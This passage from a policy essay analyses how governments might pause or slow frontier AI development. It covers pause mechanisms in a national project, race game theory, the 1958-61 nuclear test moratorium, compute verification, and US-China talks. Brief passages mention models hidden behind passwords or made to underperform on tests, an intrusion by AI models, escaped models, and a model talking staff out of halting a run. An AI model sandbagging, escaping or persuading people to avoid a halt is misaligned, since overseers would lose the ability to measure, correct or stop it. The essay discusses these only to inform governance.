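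The extra time in the second row comes from companies stopping together, which does not require a common owner. A law that halted all frontier training would have the same effect. Forethought suggests that developers could be required to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. A merger would add time only if pooling computing power lengthened the American lead by more than China's response shortened it.

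A lead also improves safety only if the government uses it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend. The administration is willing to delay some releases, since it restricted two companies' models in June 2026 over security concerns, but it has not shown that it is as willing to delay research.

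### Could rivals catch up sooner?

Nobody can measure these leads precisely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that a developer can deliberately make its model perform badly or hide some of its abilities behind a password. Testers cannot reliably find the upper limit of a model's abilities, and public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. To measure a lead, American officials would also need to know how many chips China can make or smuggle in.

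Overestimating a rival can be as harmful as underestimating one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some Manhattan Project scientists later thought false beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. A national AI project should therefore keep its intelligence staff separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster. This precaution is sensible, but the president and the project's military customers could also have an incentive to exaggerate.

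Foreign developers can also learn from the leader by training on its models' answers, reading its research or stealing its weights. A country that stole the weights just before a pause would have almost no gap left to close. But a developer that relied on the leader's new public models would lose that help during a pause, so it might take longer than three to seven months to catch up.

A national project could protect its model weights better than most companies. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would create a dilemma: if spies can get in, rivals keep pace with the project, but if they can't, a rival that fears losing its independence has more reason to attack.

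### How to design a project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but describes how a project could stay able to pause. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of stopping the run.

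The person who raised the alarm might have to justify it to two internal safety teams within an hour. If the danger seemed credible, the case would go to a board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt.

Secrecy would not hinder the first few hours of such a pause, because everyone involved would already have access to the work. Like OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alerts, this procedure stops work before anyone has proved it dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse the procedure, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause and get a quick answer. Military leaders would probably prefer that version, but it would bring back some of the delay the procedure is meant to remove.

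To get warnings to the president, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed would help in an emergency, but the Soviet reactor engineers' warnings reached people with power and still had little effect.

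A longer pause would depend on the board, a group of civilian experts with binding authority from Congress. Before a model entered its next stage of training or gained access to more systems, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead would be safe. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that researchers won't be able to make a full safety case for much more advanced models in time, and that pauses will therefore probably be necessary.

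Such a board would be a stronger check than the defense secretary's review of weapons that go over budget, or the 1945 panel of four physicists, which could only give advice. But if the president nominated the board, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, its members might share the president's desire to win. If the project were secret, outside scientists could not check the board's reasoning, and many of the best-qualified critics might already work for it.

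Employees who disagreed with their managers could use a channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. Rotblat had no such protection when he left Los Alamos. Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger," but that danger would be hard to demonstrate for a kind of accident that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

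The project would also have internal auditors and a separate team to estimate its risks. They could replace some of the scrutiny that competitors and outside researchers now provide, but not all of it. Hugging Face, an outside company, was the first to notice the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July 2026. If the project were secret, fewer outsiders would be able to recognize such an incident, and they would have fewer ways to report it.

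### Could the project abandon its goal?

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if they find they can't do it safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses what might convince them that they can't. If researchers can't even stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, for example, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties.

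The project could then switch to developing the technology to enforce a halt. Some staff could keep their jobs, as some did when Nixon turned part of the biological weapons laboratory into a cancer research center. But the people in charge might have to give up their power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what incentives could persuade them to do so, but does not work out an answer. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone, which is a reason to doubt that good evidence would be enough to persuade them.

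Starting the alternative early is one way to make the switch easier. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting up a separate team, perhaps at a national laboratory, to develop ways to check compliance with a future agreement. This team would not need access to the project's models, so it could work more openly and collaborate with other countries. It would depend less on the military's support than other safeguards would, although the government could still cut its budget.

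If the United States paused because of a serious danger, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that it tell China, ideally with evidence of what the model could do, and seek a treaty. Military officials might object that the evidence would reveal American capabilities. China might also suspect a trick, especially if the project had been secret until then.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for governments to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) are also reasons not to race. People who favor racing assume that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other military, and that governments understand this.

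If both assumptions are true, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. AI would also have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Losing control would be disastrous, because the AI would by assumption be stronger than any army. Even if the project kept control, the few people running it could overpower the rest of the country, including the democratic institutions the project was supposed to protect.

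The argument is weaker if a government wants better AI for ordinary military or economic advantages and doesn't expect to dominate the world, because a rival would then have less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues also think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of it. The researchers see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, though it may start if it believes the United States is doing so.

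Katzke and Futerman compare the situation to a game in which each government chooses whether to race or hold back. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other government will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is greater than one in nine. Neither government would need to trust the other very much. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

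The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If a government valued winning at 12 instead of 2, racing would be its best choice whatever the other did. Aschenbrenner's argument for staying ahead implies a high value for winning, and people who agree with him would be the most likely to propose a national project and volunteer to run it.

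## Could rival governments slow AI down together?

Rival governments have paused a dangerous program together before. From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons, though no treaty required this. Each had to decide whether to believe a competitor it could only partly observe, as the United States and China would if they tried to slow AI down.

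### The nuclear test moratorium

Governments were under pressure to stop testing nuclear weapons because fallout was turning up in milk. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the United States and Britain did. They were about to start their own tests and went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to begin in Geneva. All three countries hurried to finish their tests. The Soviets set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

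Eisenhower's promise not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959. He said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it first, and Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless Western countries did. From then on, the pause depended on separate public statements, which either leader could withdraw in a day.

Aircraft could detect tests in the atmosphere by collecting radioactive dust far from the site, but small underground tests were easier to hide because they look much like earthquakes on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could pick up underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Data from new American tests soon made this look optimistic. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge cavity could seem up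 to 300 times smaller than it was. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit about 20 suspicious sites a year, but the Soviets offered three visits and regarded more as spying.

Nobody had settled what counted as a nuclear test. In 1960 and 1961, Los Alamos secretly ran about 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government decided that these did not break its promise to stop testing. An agreement on AI would also need to define the boundary between a small experiment and a training run.

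The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months. It justified the decision by citing the confrontation over Berlin, which was near its worst, and France, which had never promised not to test and had begun testing in 1960. But the Soviet government must have spent months preparing such a large series, and Kennedy had almost no warning. He resumed underground tests two weeks after the announcement. The following March he said Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium."

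In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests that would not require inspectors. He refused, but after the Cuban missile crisis he accepted similar terms. The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect violations with its own instruments. It left out underground tests. Fallout dropped sharply, but the United States and the Soviet Union each tested more bombs after the treaty than before it, so the ban did little to slow the arms race.

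### Whose promises can a rival trust?

Khrushchev broke his promise without obvious political damage at home. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon explained why democratic leaders might find this harder. In his model, two governments confront each other in public, and a leader who backs down loses support at home. This loss, which he called an audience cost, grows as the confrontation continues. Eventually a leader would lose more by backing down than by fighting, so the other side has reason to believe the leader will fight. Fearon expected that voters could punish a leader more easily than an autocrat's subjects could, which would make threats from democracies more believable.

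Jessica Weeks tested this in 2008 by measuring how often countries fought back when another country threatened or used force. She found that democracies' threats were not significantly more believable than those of most autocracies. In a one-party state, senior officials can remove a leader who embarrasses them, and foreign governments know this. Personal dictators, who control the careers and safety of everyone around them, made less believable threats.

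Fearon and Weeks studied threats. A promise of restraint is different because the people who can punish a leader may want him to break it. By their standard, the Soviet Union of 1961 should have been fairly trustworthy, since Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him and did so in 1964, but Soviet weapons designers and generals had no reason to punish him for letting them test. An AI slowdown would have the same weakness in either country if the leader depended mainly on people who wanted to go faster.

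China may also have moved closer to the kind of regime that Weeks found less believable. Xi Jinping ended presidential term limits in 2018 and has removed many senior generals, so his colleagues may be less able to punish him than Khrushchev's were. But he has led China since 2012 and can keep a policy in place for years, while American policy can change with an election. In 2015, the United States joined China and other countries in a deal to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear work. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

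American openness partly makes up for the risk that a new president would abandon an agreement. If an American company broke the agreement, its employees might tell reporters or Congress, whereas the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned it. Inspections could reassure the United States about hidden Chinese work, but they could not assure China that the winner of the 2028 election would keep the agreement.

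### What would a slowdown limit?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree to avoid a race before either seriously regulates its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that it may be better to start at home and extend the rules abroad later. They offer four options:

| Rule | Example | What auditors would check |
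|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on better models | All computing power serves outside users | How companies use their computing power |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside users, 25% for published safety research | The shares, and whether the research is public |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do the research |
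| Limit on risk | Under 1% existential risk per month | Estimates by outside risk assessors |

They would start with the simplest rule and move to harder ones as governments got better at enforcing them. But they would choose between the minimum shares and the restriction to older models.

The minimum shares would leave 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including secret work on better models. That would be a severe cut, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 imply that OpenAI put about 70% of its computing power into research and development. Auditors would only check that the company had published the code and results, without having to judge whether a project was really about safety. The theory is that a company has little reason to develop capabilities its rivals can read about. The government would also measure the models and adjust the shares if progress was still too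 fast.

Limiting risk directly comes closest to the actual goal, but nobody can measure a 1% existential risk precisely. The example is also less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed just below 1% every month would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe over a year. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective estimates leave room for incompetence or abuse by the government.

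They think the US government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. That seems right for a simple pause on training, which companies know how to carry out. The government's legal authority to require one is much less certain, because Congress has passed no law for this purpose.

The halt proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would go further and cover the whole world. Before deciding on one, governments would build an "Off Switch," meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop frontier development on demand. A government that doubts AI could cause extinction might still want this, for example to keep terrorists from using dangerous models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a halt, made the proposal and concedes that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

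### Counting chips and checking what they do

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a more detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

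A rough calculation shows how the two limits fit together. Suppose an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The time needed to reach the limit is then

time = 10^24 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Number of H100s | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

Someone hiding 16 chips in a basement would need years to break the limit, but a large data center could do it overnight. Inspectors therefore need to know what a data center's chips are doing, and counting them once a year wouldn't show that.

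Governments would first need to count advanced AI chips, which is easier than counting most equipment because a few factories make nearly all of them. Governments could record chips as they leave the factory and match them to declared data centers. Chips that have already been sold or smuggled are harder to find, though a large hidden data center would still need a lot of electricity and cooling, which could reveal it.

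In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips are used. Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. A company would not have to publish its model, but someone would have to put trustworthy software on the chips and give inspectors a secure place to work. Rival governments have never tried this with each other.

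These methods work best on large training runs, much as the instruments of 1963 worked best on nuclear explosions in the open air. They would miss a better algorithm developed on a few chips. The draft treaty would also ban some research, but that ban would be much harder to verify, and developers would probably put more effort into whatever the agreement did not cover. The 1963 treaty reduced fallout even though testing moved underground, but a limit on large training runs would achieve less if companies could reach the same dangerous capabilities another way.

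### What would happen after a breach?

If a company broke the rules, its government could fine it or shut down its data center, but if the government itself were cheating, other countries would have to respond. Under MIRI's draft treaty, they could start with measures such as trade sanctions and escalate to sabotage or force if a country seemed close to building superintelligence.

The threat of force might deter a country from cheating on a joint slowdown, but it could start a war over a misread satellite image. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world in which countries hold AI back only by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and rates the risk of war in that world as high. Each side would need to see enough of the other's work to know when to act. A country that could see that much might prefer an agreement with inspections.

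Countries could also withdraw from an agreement, as the 1963 treaty allows with three months' notice. If an AI agreement had the same rule, the other countries could not catch up in three months with a rival that had secretly prepared for a large training run, just as Kennedy could not quickly match a test series that the Soviets had planned for months. An AI agreement would need to restrict preparations as well as training, or keep the chips under joint control until the notice period ended.

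### What China has said

For years, Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that regulation should ensure "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments." MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. In July 2026 Xi called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." MIRI selected the statements to show that China might cooperate, so the collection leaves out much of what Chinese leaders say about wanting to develop AI quickly.

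In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026), Xi described AI as a new engine of economic growth, encouraged open-source development and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also warned against creating a new historical injustice for poorer countries, and asked governments not to stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. China would therefore probably reject an agreement that preserved the current American lead or kept poorer countries from catching up.

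China has also set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding document in Shanghai that month, including Russia and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. A joint slowdown would need the United States, which is not a member.

China responded with hostility to the American companies' September call to slow down. Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. He was answering a question about an essay that combined a slowdown with measures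 against China, so his reply does not show how the government would respond to an offer of equal limits.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments made AI part of their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," where the Chinese version has "AI."

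Some people compared the channel to the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a few weeks before they signed the test ban treaty. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments did not make clear which incidents they would report or what they would tell each other. A warning about an escaped model could help the other country protect its computers, but it would not limit what either country trained next. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

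Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help with a later agreement, because governments need similar tests to tell whether a model has passed a limit.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's broader call for the two countries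 to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. Neither side described a way to check compliance.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Trump administration evidently sees no contradiction between talking about safety and trying to stay ahead.

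### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact." The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

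The G20 has an advantage over the new organization in Shanghai because it includes both the United States and China. But its members decide by consensus, and its declarations do not bind them. As Burnham described it, the compact contains no limit on training or computing power. Independent checks could still become a basis for such a limit if both China and the United States let outsiders examine their models.

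### Would China slow down?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Hajdari wrote in the summer of 2026 that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the leading public American ones.

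Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less American work to copy or steal.

How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. As an illustration, call that share k. Let r be the speed of American progress, where 1 is normal and 0 is a complete pause. Chinese developers continue their own work at full speed, but the part that depends on copying slows with the Americans, so

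Chinese speed = (1 − k) + k × r

If the United States starts L months ahead, the time before China catches up is

T = L / ((1 − k) × (1 − r))

With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from copying | United States pauses | United States works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

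Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from copying. The formula probably overstates the effect, because Chinese developers could keep learning for a while from models that American companies have already released, and could move staff from copying to original research. They would also have more reason to do original work as they got closer to the frontier. But even if copying accounts for only half of Chinese progress, the United States could pause for about twice as long as the objection implies.

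The shortage of advanced chips also limits how fast China could go alone. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind." He has an interest in saying that American restrictions work, but Chinese companies do much of their frontier training on foreign chips. If the United States slowed its companies and kept its chip restrictions, it could hold its lead longer. China would then have little reason to join a slowdown, since it would accept limits on its models while the restrictions kept it behind.

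An equal agreement would probably require the United States to offer something in return, such as access to chips in jointly monitored data centers. That would be hard for a president who says "whoever wins AI, wins." China would have to let foreign inspectors into facilities it considers important to its security. The Soviet Union refused much less intrusive inspections, offering only three visits a year.

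In the spring of 1958, the United States ignored the Soviet offer to stop nuclear testing because its own tests were about to begin. By the autumn, each side had finished a round of tests and expected the other to stop too. AI companies release new models every few months, so it may be harder to find a time when neither side expects to gain something soon. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to limit AI training if the other did. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
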